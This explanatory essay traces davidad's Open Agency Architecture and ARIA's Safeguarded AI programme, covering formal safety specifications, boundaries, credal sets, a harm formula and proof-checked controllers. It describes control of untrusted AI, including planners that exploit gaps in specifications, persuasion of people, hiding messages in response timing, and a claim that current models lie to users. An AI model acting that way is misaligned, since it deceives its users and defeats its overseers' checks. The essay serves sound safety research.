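# How formal safety specifications would be written in davidad's Open Agency Architecture and ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

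## The proposal and the programme that grew out of it

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public agency that funds ambitious science and technology. It grew out of the Open Agency Architecture, a plan that the software engineer David Dalrymple, who goes by davidad, posted online in December 2022. Both are based on the idea that a powerful AI system should not act in the world until there is a mathematical proof that it will keep within agreed safety limits. Engineers already produce such proofs for some small, critical pieces of software. davidad wanted them for AI systems that run power grids or supply chains, and eventually for AI far more capable than people.

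A proof establishes only the statement it proves, so if that statement leaves out some kind of harm, a system with a valid proof can still cause that harm. Nora Ammann, the programme's current director, wrote in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that "a proof is only as strong as the specification it checks against", and that getting specifications right for real systems remains hard. Someone therefore has to define "safe" precisely enough for a proof to use.

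An engineer designing the controller of a passenger lift might require that the doors never stand open while the car is between floors. This requirement becomes a formal specification when it is written in a mathematical language, so that a proof can show whether the system meets it. The controller's code alone does not determine how the physical doors and car behave, so the engineer also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the surroundings may respond to what the system does. It might include how long the motor takes to stop a full car or how late a door sensor may report. A verifier then checks whether the controller meets the specification within that model. Researchers call approaches that combine these parts guaranteed safe AI.

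The proof stops applying if the sensor reports later than the model allows. It also doesn't cover a lift car that stops level with a floor and keeps its doors shut for a day, if nobody thought to forbid that in the specification. Dalrymple (2024) makes the same point about AI in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis that launched the ARIA programme. Requirements on a program's inputs and outputs can express some useful properties but not physical safety, so the specification has to refer to events in the environment.

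### The Open Agency Architecture

davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, asked what kind of AI system could help people end the "acute risk period", the years in which badly controlled AI could cause a catastrophe, without creating new risks worse than the status quo. His answer builds on the open agency model of Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford. Much writing on AI risk imagines a single dominant agent that forms its own goals, plans in secret and then acts. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, proposes something closer to a well-run organisation. Some models generate many competing plans, others criticise them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan in bounded tasks with budgets and deadlines. The division is one of roles. The same very capable model could fill any of them.

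A commenter on Drexler's text objected that parts which are each mostly aligned might still add up to a system that is not, for instance because every part gains from a larger budget. Unlike Drexler's version, davidad's addresses this objection. It keeps the separate roles and adds a proof about the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that is finally deployed.

In davidad's plan, AI "modellers" draft a description of the world from scientific data, and people review the drafts much as programmers review code. "Elicitors" help people express what they want in the same formal language. Some elicitors instead search for futures that satisfy everything written so far but that people would hate. A planner searches for a policy that, according to the model, does well by the stated wishes, while a verified simulator looks for ways that policy could go wrong. After the stakeholders approve the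 result, a top-level policy starts to act and assigns short, time-limited tasks to narrower systems. davidad pointed to MuZero, a game-playing program that plans using a learned model, as evidence that separating modelling from planning need not reduce performance. His plan requires a model that humans can read, and he conceded that nobody had trained MuZero's model to be readable.

The plan depends on four hypotheses:

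- **Scientific sufficiency:** people can train a purely descriptive world model that is accurate enough for ending the acute risk period and that a group of humans fully understands.
- **Deontic sufficiency:** a short, human-understandable list of forbidden features is enough to make existential safety highly probable.
- **Model-checking feasibility:** AI-assisted proof methods can put high-confidence bounds on a policy's behaviour, and can do so soon enough for developers to gain by switching to them.
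- **Time-bounded optimisation:** a system with a limited time horizon can perform well without locking in the future beyond it.

davidad found all four plausible and argued that if one of them failed, the failure would show before deployment, so that the attempt would end as "a flop rather than a catastrophe". For model checking this is easy to accept: no proof arrives, and nobody switches anything on. For deontic sufficiency it is much less obvious. A list that omits a serious harm blocks no proof. What stands between the omission and deployment is human review, with help from those hostile elicitors.

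The same limit applies to his reply on inner misalignment, the worry that an AI system may behave well in training and pursue other goals afterwards. He wrote that model checking could rule out such behaviour entirely, whatever its cause, but only relative to the formal specification.

### The gatekeeper workflow

By early 2024 davidad was a programme director at ARIA, and he added a note to the 2022 post saying that his new thesis had largely superseded it. The thesis centres on the gatekeeper, a workflow that lets an AI system go into operation only after a checker has accepted its safety proof.

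1. Developers start from a pretrained frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general models of the day, and make several copies. They hold the copies that will help with modelling to roughly human level.
2. These copies work with people. One helps stakeholders turn a discussion of risks and benefits into numerical safety requirements. Others talk with scientists, read papers or process data, and propose changes to the world model.
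3. Every proposed change enters a version-control system, the kind of tool programmers use to track edits, and humans audit it. The product is a full safety specification, including the range of conditions in which the AI system must stay safe.
4. Another copy, possibly far more capable than people, goes through reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) until it does the job in a way that lends itself to verification. A separate AI system searches for a proof that it meets the specification.
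5. The search yields a proof certificate, which is evidence that a small, trusted program can check, however the evidence came about. If the program accepts it, the operators deploy the system that the proof covers, and no other.

Nobody has to trust the most powerful components here, because an untrustworthy proof-searcher can waste time but cannot get a false proof past a sound checker. Trust does matter for the copies that help draft the specification, because an error there becomes part of the statement proved. This is presumably why, in the thesis, they stay near human level and people review each change.

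Dalrymple sets the gatekeeper against the usual ways of testing a model before release. An evaluation puts a finite set Q of questions to the model, samples its answers and estimates how often they are unsafe. One bad answer shows that there is a problem. A clean result shows little, because users will phrase requests in ways that Q does not contain and will build the model into larger programs that call it again and again. Red-teaming, in which skilled users try to provoke the worst behaviour they can, brings in human ingenuity, but people cannot try everything. In simplified form, the two conditions for release are:

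- **Evaluation:** the estimated probability of an unsafe answer, over the questions in Q, is at most p%.
- **Gatekeeper:** for every condition C in I, the probability that events take an unsafe course is at most p%.

Here I is an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. The second bound still permits harm with probability up to p, and it covers only the starting conditions in I, which people specified. An evaluation examines the real model in a few situations, while the proof covers every situation in a description but gives no protection in situations the description omits. Dalrymple's partial remedy is to keep checking during operation. Software compares incoming data with the world model and flags divergences. In some designs, a controller that cannot certify its next action switches to a simpler backup that it has already shown can return the system to safety.

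Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas, each of which took on one reason for thinking the whole approach hopeless.

| Technical area in 2024 | Claim to challenge | Planned demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, Scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world | A tool with which domain experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications, for example of power grids or epidemics |
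| TA2, Machine Learning | Even with a specification, training an AI system that provably meets it would not be competitive | A controller that, in simulation, has proven safety bounds and also outperforms uncertified ones |
| TA3, Applications | Even if such systems existed, the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead | An organisation that keeps one in real production |

The other two areas depend on settling the claim about specification, because a controller with proven bounds is of little use if the bounds concern the wrong thing.

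The thesis also had the political aim of persuading governments and companies that, for a limited period, they should use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Dalrymple modelled their choice as a two-player game in which an accident scores 0 and winning the race with mainstream AI and no accident scores 1. For a successful programme, he assumed a ten-year wait during which safe systems deliver about 17% of the economic value of mainstream ones. Each player then expects 0.66 if both choose safe designs and 0.28 if both choose mainstream AI. A player who chooses safety alone expects 0.08, and one who chooses mainstream AI alone expects 0.51. Each player therefore does best by matching the other, so restraint lasts only as long as each expects it of the other. The inputs are assumptions, including a 50% chance of an accident with mainstream AI, which Dalrymple chose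 as the least confident figure available. The game shows how much the 2024 plan depended on international agreement.

### The change of course

ARIA allocated £59m to the programme, which began in mid-2024. Nine research teams were working in the applications area by April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA planned a single £18m award for the machine-learning area, to go to a non-profit with strong governance and security. Dalrymple had warned that success in this area would make AI easier to misuse, even though it would also make accidents rarer.

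ARIA never made the award. In an interview published on 28 November as ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he had expected. A dedicated team to train models for the gatekeeper workflow now looked much less valuable, because he expected general-purpose models to have many of the necessary abilities soon. When he told colleagues that he would more likely than not select no team, ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not simply stop, and they did. The decision reflected a judgement about who would build the capabilities. The programme also gave up the test it had designed to find out whether a certified controller can beat uncertified ones, and the decision left that question unsettled.

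ARIA next changed the applications area, dropping a planned call for projects on cyber-physical systems (those in which software controls physical processes) but continuing existing projects. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, explains that the original plan had allowed for the possibility that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which events had since ruled out. A gatekeeper makes most sense when users can reach powerful AI only through it, and by then they could reach it in other ways.

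davidad moved to the role of technical adviser. Ammann, who had helped to run the programme since before its launch, took over as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, names two developments behind the change. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the £18m went to a larger effort on tools. And timely international consensus on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme turned towards making society more resilient. That second development removes the expectation of mutual restraint on which Dalrymple's game depended.

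The numbering also changed, which can confuse readers of the older documents. TA1 is now called Tooling and covers theory, software infrastructure, human-AI interaction and sociotechnical integration. TA2 used to mean machine learning and now means applications, with cybersecurity first. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Cybersecurity is attractive in practice because, according to Ammann's letter, AI agents are getting good at finding proofs, which is the hard part of verifying software. She writes that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. The programme now aims to find out whether AI agents can do this for industry-grade software. In a 2025 benchmark that she cites, with over 12,000 specifications, off-the-shelf models wrote code that passed verification in 27% to 82% of tasks, depending on the proof language. The models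 were given the specification for each task and did not have to write it.

By November 2026 ARIA was spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A further call is open on a rolling basis. According to the funding page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, teams in this call must state their threat models and assumptions, and a central red team attacks each verified system. The programme thus uses red-teaming, which the 2024 thesis treated as an inadequate substitute for proof, to check the assumptions behind each proof.

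davidad's own view on whether AI safety still needs this route has changed a lot. In the 2026 dialogue *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he and Vals discuss his view that language models have absorbed enough human moral understanding that further development will, more likely than not, turn out well. He puts the remaining risk at 5 to 8%, which he still calls unacceptable. He sees little hope in international governance, and describes the ARIA tools as a way for fleets of AI agents to build verified software, hardware and eventually physical technologies.

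Gabriel Alfour challenged the same optimism in another dialogue with davidad that year, objecting that current models regularly lie to their users. davidad agreed that they often try to. He said his evidence for optimism was their apparent moral sense, since nobody had yet given them great power and watched the result. That is weak evidence for so large a change of mind, and he does not rely on it for critical systems. When asked about using AI in those systems, he answered "definitely not without requiring them to use formal verification tools".

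## Deciding what to forbid: limits on harm instead of a full account of human values

The engineer who specifies a lift can forbid open doors between floors without asking what makes a ride pleasant. davidad wants a similar economy for powerful AI. Nobody has managed to write down everything people value, but a specification may not need that if it rules out the events that would ruin everything else. This is the idea behind his deontic sufficiency hypothesis. ("Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions.)

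### What the hypothesis claims

davidad framed the hypothesis in terms of features of finite trajectories. A trajectory is one possible history of the world, as the world model describes it, over a limited period. Each feature gives that history a score in the range (−∞, 0]. The score is 0 if nothing of the forbidden kind happens, and it falls as more of it happens. According to the hypothesis, there are features f₁, …, fₙ for which all of the following hold:

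- People can understand the features.
- If every feature is near 0, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable, meaning that humanity avoids extinction and comparably permanent disasters.
- Technology within the reach of science can, with high probability, hold every feature at 0.

The last condition excludes lists so strict that no useful system could satisfy them. davidad also allowed for an initial period in which the system builds planetary-scale infrastructure. During that period, he would score the system only on the difference its own actions make. Otherwise, every murder it failed to prevent would count against it.

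The ceiling at 0 means that a system cannot offset a death with benefits. Scoring whole histories also matters because, if only the final state counted, a good ending could justify any means of reaching it, as davidad points out in *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023).

An earlier version shows why each feature needs its own limit. In August 2022 davidad described a "night watchman", an AI that would give its citizens basic security and do nothing else. The post *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* records his formula, which scores the world by its worst-off citizen. This rule stops the AI from trading anyone's safety for other people's gains. But once one citizen's score is −10, lowering another's to −9 doesn't change the world's score. Keeping every feature near 0 avoids this problem, provided that the features cover each person.

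### Why less than human values might be enough

davidad's argument places the list between two extremes. At one end is everything that humanity would endorse if it knew more and had thought for longer, an ideal that AI theorists call coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. At the other end is the bare demand not to kill everyone. *Safety first*, a post that collects his statements on the subject, gives the relation as a chain:

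All principles that human CEV would endorse ⇒ Q ⇒ Don't kill everyone

The property Q holds in every history that satisfies all of humanity's considered principles, and only in histories where humanity has not been wiped out. davidad finds it plausible that some natural property lies in the "vast moral gulf" between satisfying all those principles and merely surviving. The width of the gulf suggests that there are many candidates for Q, but it doesn't show that any of them is short enough for people to write down and check. Q also has to require much more than survival, because humanity would survive in a world where everyone is kept alive in permanent captivity.

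In the comments under his 2022 post, davidad argued for writing such a property formally because people's informal judgements of plans are buggy and inconsistent, both between people and within one person. Q would limit some of the most important bad things and guarantee a minimum of good ones, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. He compared it to law. Societies have defined what is definitely bad in increasingly formal terms, and he thinks this has greatly reduced it.

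The comparison with law is only partly fair, because judges interpret statutes according to their purpose and legislators amend them after someone finds a loophole. A proof shows only that a system complies with the specification as written, and that system may search for loopholes harder than any lawyer. To compensate, davidad relies on the hostile elicitors and a time limit after which people can revise the specification.

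*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023), an explanation of the plan that davidad proofread, reports a more everyday example of his. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. This limit is conservative, easy to measure and requires no judgement of the music's quality. It works because scientists know how loud sound damages the ear. However, it would not stop a system from deafening someone with a drug, and a planner that gains by doing so has a reason to find one.

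A list of forbidden harms is much easier to trust for a few weeks than for decades. The 2022 post suggested that the founding coalition might let the top-level policy run for some decades. By the following spring, according to Kolly and Segerie, davidad was optimistic about a list that would ensure safety for a few weeks, until somebody found a better solution. They warned that relying on a partial list for decades could be risky, since the system would have great influence the whole time. Relying on it for only a few weeks, however, requires people to be able to stop and revise a system that is by then doing important work.

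### Boundaries as the content of the list

So far the list of things to forbid is empty. davidad's leading candidate is a ban on violating boundaries, the lines between people (or other protected things) and their surroundings. In a comment under the post on boundaries and morality, he called this "my current best hope for deontic sufficiency".

The mathematical idea comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, whose *«Boundaries», Part 3a* defines a boundary as an approximate, directed Markov blanket. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* starts with a person and an environment, each of which influences its own future, and a layer between them that includes the skin and the senses. This layer is a Markov blanket if the person and the environment affect each other only through it, so that someone who already knew the layer's state would learn nothing more about the person by examining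 the environment. "Directed" means that the layer has a passive part, through which the world affects the person, and an active part, through which the person affects the world. Seeing a knife affects a person through the passive part in the ordinary way, but being stabbed does not, and a specification could forbid influence of that kind.

This approach is attractive because software might find such layers in a world model without first learning ethics, but it has technical difficulties. In statistics, a Markov blanket belongs to a particular model, so its location depends on which variables the modellers chose. Markov blankets also handle movement badly. Suppose the variables describe small fixed regions of space and a grasshopper may hop left or right. The regions that make up its surface then depend on which way it hops, so no fixed set of variables follows it. In the 2024 dialogue *What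 does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad called the formalism's single global clock "clearly inadequate" and preferred to record only which events come causally before which.

In the same dialogue he explained that his ultimate aim was to formalise three injunctions, a division he borrowed from the philosopher Garrett Cullity:

- **Do no harm.** The system must not damage what lies inside a person's boundary.
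- **Respect autonomy.** It must not take over decisions that belong to the person.
- **Do not exclude people from cooperation.** davidad called this the most ambitious of the three. A system that can predict people in detail might treat them as scenery. Boundaries could pick out the humans in its model, so that the specification can define a game in which they count as players.

He admitted that he had not thought much about the last idea. The person he was talking to objected that if somebody has a complete scan of your brain and can simulate you, you are no longer independent of them in the relevant sense, and the boundary disappears. One would expect the systems that the injunction is meant to restrain to predict people that well.

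davidad also agreed that boundaries cannot be the whole list. Clean air and clean water are not obviously inside anyone's boundary, so the specification has to protect them separately, along with what he hopes is a small number of other things. The night watchman's formula already contained one such addition, a minimum of access to natural resources.

### Hard cases

A ban on crossing boundaries works best against violence and pandemics, because a bullet or a virus enters the body from outside. Cancer usually begins inside, and davidad accepts that the system would probably not be allowed to cure it, because reaching the tumour would breach the body's boundary. This reduces the system's benefits but doesn't weaken the safety claim. Cancer caused by a factory's fumes is different, because the fumes crossed the boundary first.

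Surgery is a harder case, which davidad raised himself. A patient may want a surgeon to cut out a tumour, but a system that only guards skin against blades would stop the operation. Critch's fuller version would let people follow agreed protocols for opening their own boundaries. davidad thinks it would be strictly better than his own version if it worked, but he did not see how to work out the mathematics. Without that mathematics, the specification needs some other account of consent, and consent counts only if the patient understood the operation and nobody forced the decision. Specifying those conditions requires some of the ethics that boundaries were supposed to leave out.

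A commenter on the dialogue asked whether euthanasia is always a violation, if bodily boundaries exist to preserve life. Consent and survival conflict in this case, and the geometry of the body does not determine which should take priority. The same commenter asked about toxins. Breathing out near someone exposes them to carbon dioxide, and a host may serve a guest a little or a lot of alcohol. Small boundary crossings like these happen constantly, so the specification needs a threshold for each substance, like the 80-decibel limit. The commenter suggested following existing law wherever several boundaries are defensible. This would make such systems easier to deploy, but part of the list would then depend on political choices, which raises the question of who makes them.

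In the most damaging case, AI systems take over the whole economy, wait until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining it, so everyone starves without any boundary being crossed. One defender of boundaries replied that breaking an agreement to support people is a kind of theft and so counts as a violation, but this stretches the idea far beyond skin and cell membranes. The guaranteed minimum of resources handles the case more simply, which suggests that the additions matter as much to the safety claim as the boundaries do.

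### Can any list be long enough?

Cases like this lead some critics to reject the whole approach. One commenter argued that no finite set of rules would ensure existential safety, and that following only a rule against interference could lead to a dystopia. On this view, ethics is a style of behaviour that people keep working out, and no formula captures it. davidad can accept most of that, because he needs the list only to make catastrophe improbable for a limited time, not to capture ethics. A narrower form of the objection is harder for him to set aside. Nobody knows how to tell when the list is complete, and a planner optimised for performance will tend to find any gaps in it.

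Engineers sometimes avoid this problem by listing what is allowed. Steve Omohundro, who wrote a paper on provably safe AI with Max Tegmark, gives the example of machines that synthesise DNA. A biosafety board would approve certain sequences, and the machine would refuse to make anything else. This would block dangerous sequences that nobody foresaw, but also harmless ones that the board has not yet considered. It is difficult to imagine writing a similar list of permitted histories for the whole world.

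Another commenter pointed out that philosophers have argued about rules of this kind since at least the 1970s, when Robert Nozick defended a minimal state that does little beyond protecting people from force and fraud. Boundary ethics faces the same disputes as that libertarian tradition, including whether one person's boundary may be violated to prevent five other violations. Allowing this turns the rule into a calculation of the least total harm, but if it is forbidden, the system must stand by while an attacker proceeds. davidad has suggested that a night watchman would need to threaten force credibly while also defending the boundaries of aggressors, but this mostly restates the difficulty.

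Philosophers in the republican tradition add that people who have a master are not free, even if the master never interferes with them. A population that depends on an AI system's continued restraint is in a similar position. davidad's other injunctions and his minimum of resources go beyond Nozick, but he has not worked out how to rank them when they conflict.

### How the claim shrank

The later programme avoided many of these disputes by asking less of the specification.

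| Version | What the specification would secure | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Existential safety for the world, for a limited time | A short list covers every likely route to catastrophe, and the world model includes those routes |
| 2024 | A limit on the probability of harm in one application, such as a power grid | Experts can list the harms of that application, and enough such systems can protect society from rogue AI |
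| 2026 | Stated properties of particular components, such as the security of an operating-system core | Engineers state the right properties and threats, organisations adopt the components, and attackers cannot simply go round them |

For early demonstrations, Dalrymple sought applications that scientists already understand well and can measure, and in which small initial differences do not make every prediction unreliable. They should be difficult because they have many interacting parts. A power grid fits this description, unlike the future of civilisation. He still hoped that safeguarded systems would defend humanity against rogue AI within fifteen years, but this was now a prediction about their combined effect, which no single proof had to establish.

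After the change of course, Ammann kept limits on harm as one form that specifications could take but put cybersecurity first. Her precedent is HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, withstood sustained attack by testers. In ARIA's 2025 interview, davidad proposed a first demonstration, a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and air traffic control. A firewall is a boundary in Critch's sense, because it separates a local network from everything outside. It is far easier to specify than a human being, because engineers designed both the network and the channels through which traffic may enter.

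The 2026 version is the most credible of the three. It no longer needs the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, because a verified firewall can be worth having even if no short list of prohibitions would be enough to keep the world safe.

### The gap between the text and what people meant

Even for a narrower task, engineers can write a specification that differs from what they mean, and a capable system satisfies what they wrote. Ammann answered this objection in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), before she became the programme's director. She argues that developers can specify which states a particular system must never enter and, separately, what it should achieve. The verifier then has to show that the system reaches its goal without entering those states. This does not require a general definition of safety, and Ammann explicitly disclaims any attempt to solve alignment,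 in the sense of giving an AI system the right goals.

In one of her examples, a narrow prohibition can remove the need for a hard prediction. Predicting how ill a virus will make somebody may require simulating the whole body. She argues that scientists could instead guarantee that it won't infect people by checking that none of its proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell. This rule would also ban some useful gene therapies, which she accepts.

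She also points to designs with a backup controller, where the verifier need only show that the backup can always recover. This is easier than proving that the advanced controller is always safe, but someone must still say which conditions count as safe, so the gap remains. She adds that AI tools can search a specification for surprising consequences, and that rival methods have the same gap in a less visible form. For example, a company that trains a model on written principles cannot easily tell how they affect the model's behaviour, while a formal specification is open for anyone to read and dispute.

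These replies answer the objection that the approach must first capture human values. They also answer the worry that some prohibitions will be missing, but only in domains that experts know well. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich objects that safety in an open world cannot be proved, because a proof would need a perfect measure of everything its makers do not know. Ammann's response amounts to avoiding open worlds as far as possible.

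### Manipulation

The human mind is the clearest example of an open world. In a comment on davidad's 2023 list, one reader imagined AI-driven persuasion so effective that it leaves everyone practically insane. To forbid this, a specification would have to distinguish manipulation from honest argument. The commenter doubted that anyone could do so without first specifying human values or settling what counts as good reasoning. A boundary does not help much, because manipulation and honest argument reach the mind through the same senses.

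davidad's reply was to keep persuasion out of the system's reach. As in the later gatekeeper workflow, the powerful AI would submit only a policy and a proof, and people would settle the moral arguments beforehand. The specification would also penalise plans that push the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. Finally, the world model would remain largely agnostic about how people behave. If nearly any reaction is possible, the planner can't count on steering people, and its safest course is to leave them alone. He conceded that someone could remove this protection by building a detailed model of how nervous systems respond to language, and he classed that as misuse, for governance to prevent.

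The commenter was not satisfied, because any useful plan changes the future in countless ways and davidad had not defined the kind of divergence that would allow those changes but rule out propaganda. Nobody in the exchange went on to define it.

Ammann's version of the same strategy limits how much an untrusted system can communicate. If the system must prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can either give that answer or decline, so it controls at most one bit of information. A commenter extended this to a limit of N uses, assuming that fewer than N bits cannot corrupt a mind. The commenter noted that nobody knows a safe value for N, that it would depend on how quickly the bits arrive, and that the system could hide a message in the time it takes to answer. Requiring a unique answer is also a problem for the many useful tasks that have more than one good answer.

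Ammann considers the approach unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whose talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* was among the critiques she was answering, replied that he is frustrated by advocates who point to closed, well-understood domains when asked whether the method is feasible, but to the dangers of current and near-future AI when asked why it matters. Ammann's post had already partly answered this objection by arguing that a workflow that produces many narrow systems could secure power, water and software against attack, whether the attacker is a person or an AI. That workflow would not protect users from what an AI system tells them.

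## Stating the limits in a formal language

The limit "The AI that runs this power grid must almost never hurt anyone" is narrow, but it is written in English. Someone has to express both the limit and the grid in mathematics before a computer can check a proof that the AI stays within the limit. TA1, the tooling part of Safeguarded AI, is designing a language for this.

### One framework for many kinds of model

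Engineers already model power grids in several mathematical languages. Differential equations describe how voltage and frequency change over time. A Markov process, in which the chances of the next event depend only on the present state, suits a transformer that fails and returns to service. A Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place, can track repair crews and spare parts. A proof about the whole grid has to combine all three kinds of model, because a failed transformer changes the voltages and a missing crew prolongs the failure.

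In the 2024 call for proposals that opened TA1, Dalrymple listed more than twenty kinds of model that the language should ideally accommodate, and several ways to join them:

- A system can switch between modes, as a grid does when a storm splits it into separate islands.
- Two systems can run side by side and agree where they meet. A transmission line and the town it supplies must agree on the power that flows between them.
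- The output of one model can set the parameters of another, so that a weather model determines what a wind farm produces.

TA1 aims at a meta-ontology, a set of rules for building models whatever they contain. The theory of differential equations is a small example, since it fixes the form of an equation but not whether the variables stand for voltages or fox populations. An ontology is a list of the kinds of thing the world contains, such as generators, people and viruses, and of the relations between them. Early AI researchers tried to write ontologies by hand. Fixing such a list would be simpler, but Dalrymple rejected this approach, citing the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that the world's complexity is endless and that designers should build in only methods for capturing it. Under TA1, experts and AI assistants supply the contents for each application. They can still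 leave out something the language is able to express, such as a household's dependence on a ventilator.

Ammann kept this aim in 2026. She is betting on category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures by how they connect, because circuits, Petri nets and the syntax of programs are all diagrams of connected objects. She compares the ambition to that of the relational model, the 1970 theory behind most modern databases.

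### Why one probability distribution is not enough

A grid company may have decades of records on how often lightning strikes a line, but none on how its staff will respond to a new AI controller or on an attack that nobody has tried. If modellers made up these probabilities, the proof would depend on invented numbers. Treating all possibilities as equally likely doesn't solve the problem, because assuming that every response time is equally likely gives a different answer from assuming that every response speed is.

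The TA1 call proposes credal sets as a baseline. A credal set is a convex set of probability distributions, which means that it includes every weighted mixture of the distributions in it. Modellers include every distribution they cannot rule out, and the safety limit must hold for all of them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) suggests a similar treatment of people, in which the model allows a range of human behaviour and the verifier must establish safety for all of it.

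The more possibilities a cautious model like this allows, the fewer controllers pass, and if staff might do anything at all, none will. The mathematics is also hard to audit. davidad planned to use infra-Bayesianism, a more general theory of the same kind, and Kolly and Segerie report a claim by Vanessa Kosoy, one of its developers, that only three people in the world fully understood it. They add that the theory helps with possibilities that people know about but cannot quantify, but not with those that nobody has considered.

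### The harm formula

The 2024 thesis contains one worked-out example of a specification. In slightly simplified notation, with each scenario ω drawn from a set Ω, it reads:

P( for some v in V: Harmed(v) in WorldModel(AIController, ω) and not Harmed(v) in WorldModel(DoNothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴

- **ω** is one scenario. It settles everything that the model leaves to chance, such as the weather and which components fail.
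- **WorldModel(AIController, ω)** is the history that follows if the AI runs the grid in that scenario.
- **WorldModel(DoNothing, ω)** is the history of the same scenario if the AI takes no action.
- **v** is any member of V, the people who could come to harm. "For some v" means at least one of them.
- **Harmed(v)** is either true or false. The modellers have to define it, perhaps as a power cut of more than four hours in a home with a ventilator.
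- **P** is the probability of everything in the brackets, which must stay below 1 in 10,000.

In words, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. The figure is an example, and people have to choose the real one. It also needs a period of time, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 every hour adds up to a better than even chance of harm within a year.

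In an invented example, engineers have two models of a grid in winter, A and B, and cannot tell which is right. Each model covers a million equally likely scenarios, so the limit allows fewer than 100 in which the AI harms somebody new.

| Scenarios out of a million in which… | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| someone comes to harm if the AI does nothing | 500 | 500 |
| someone comes to harm if the AI runs the grid | 120 | 120 |
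| the AI harms someone who would have been safe | 40 | 110 |
| **Result** | Pass | Fail |

The models agree on the totals but not on which districts lose power. In A, the AI mostly cuts off districts that would have lost power anyway, while in B it more often saves one district by cutting off another. An engineer who gave the two models equal weight would get 75 scenarios and approve the controller. The controller passes under any mixture that gives B less than about 86% of the weight. With a credal set that contains both models, the controller is judged by the worst case, which is B, and fails.

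The operators therefore have to refuse a system that, under either model, would reduce the number of scenarios with a victim from 500 to 120. This follows from the decision to forbid harm instead of weighing it against benefits. Many people would accept such a rule in medicine, where a doctor may not injure one patient to save four. It is less attractive for a grid, where any decision about scarce power leaves somebody without it.

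Better records might not settle the matter, because nobody can run the same winter evening both with and without the AI. The two totals are consistent with new harm in anywhere from 0 to 120 scenarios. The number that decides the case depends on the model's causal structure, which experts have to defend on grounds other than those records.

The formula also has gaps. A scenario with one new victim counts the same as a scenario with a thousand. The formula ignores people the AI could have saved but didn't, because they would have been harmed anyway. And since Harmed(v) is only true or false, the formula also ignores someone who dies but would otherwise have had a minor injury. A real specification could add a separate limit for each of these, but there would then be more text to check.

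### From the formula to a certificate

Once the engineers have settled on a model, an AI system may report that a controller meets the limit. It should also supply a proof certificate, so that others can check the claim without trusting the system. Checking the certificate is easier than producing it. Similarly, finding out that 8,633 is not prime takes some searching, but anyone given the factors 89 and 97 can confirm it with one multiplication.

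Some of the certificates on Dalrymple's list give every state of the system a score, which can never be negative. Suppose a checking program can confirm three facts:

- The score is at least 1 in every state that counts as a violation.
- Whatever step the world model allows, the score does not rise on average, under any distribution in the credal set.
- At the start, the score is below 0.0001.

The probability of a violation is then below 1 in 10,000, because the average score cannot exceed its starting value and every history that reaches a violation contributes at least 1 to that average. For the harm formula, a "state" would have to include two copies of the grid under the same weather and faults, one with the AI in charge and one without.

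An untrusted neural network can propose the score, since a bad proposal fails the check. Ammann considers this promising for controllers on power grids, where a conventional proof may be infeasible. The check can still be difficult, because it covers infinitely many states. Dalrymple planned to divide them into finitely many regions and prove a bound for each.

In a later revision of the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple also accepted estimates as a weaker form of evidence. These estimates are guaranteed to converge on the correct answer only as computing time grows without limit. After any finite amount of computing, an estimate may still miss a rare failure, so it cannot complete the safety argument as a certificate does.

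Network size is another obstacle. According to Kolly and Segerie, the best methods could verify networks of about a hundred neurons in 2017 and a million in 2022. Under the TA1 call, the language should be able to handle networks with 100 million parameters. Hatfield-Dodds has argued that the weights of large AI models are completely intractable to reason about, and Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, largely agrees.

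### An easier requirement: stay where the backup can recover

Engineers can avoid analysing the powerful controller at all. In the design that Dalrymple's call describes as most promising, they pair it with a simpler backup controller whose behaviour they can verify. Each time the powerful controller proposes an action, the following happens:

1. A verifier works out which states the grid could reach after that action, according to the world model.
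2. It checks that, from those states, the backup could very probably bring the grid back to a safe region.
3. If the check succeeds in time, the action goes ahead. If it fails or takes too long, the backup takes over.

The backup can take over safely because the previous check showed that it can recover from the current state. A grid that starts in a recoverable state therefore stays in one. When the checks are probabilistic, the small chances of failure at each step add up, so the chance allowed per step must be much lower than the chance allowed per year.

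This specification is much easier to write than the harm formula. It defines a region of acceptable voltages, frequencies and line loads, which grid engineers already know, whereas the harm formula requires comparing two histories for every resident. It also helps answer Andrew Dickson's objection that proofs about AI will only ever cover short periods, because each check needs to look only a step or two ahead, provided that another check follows.

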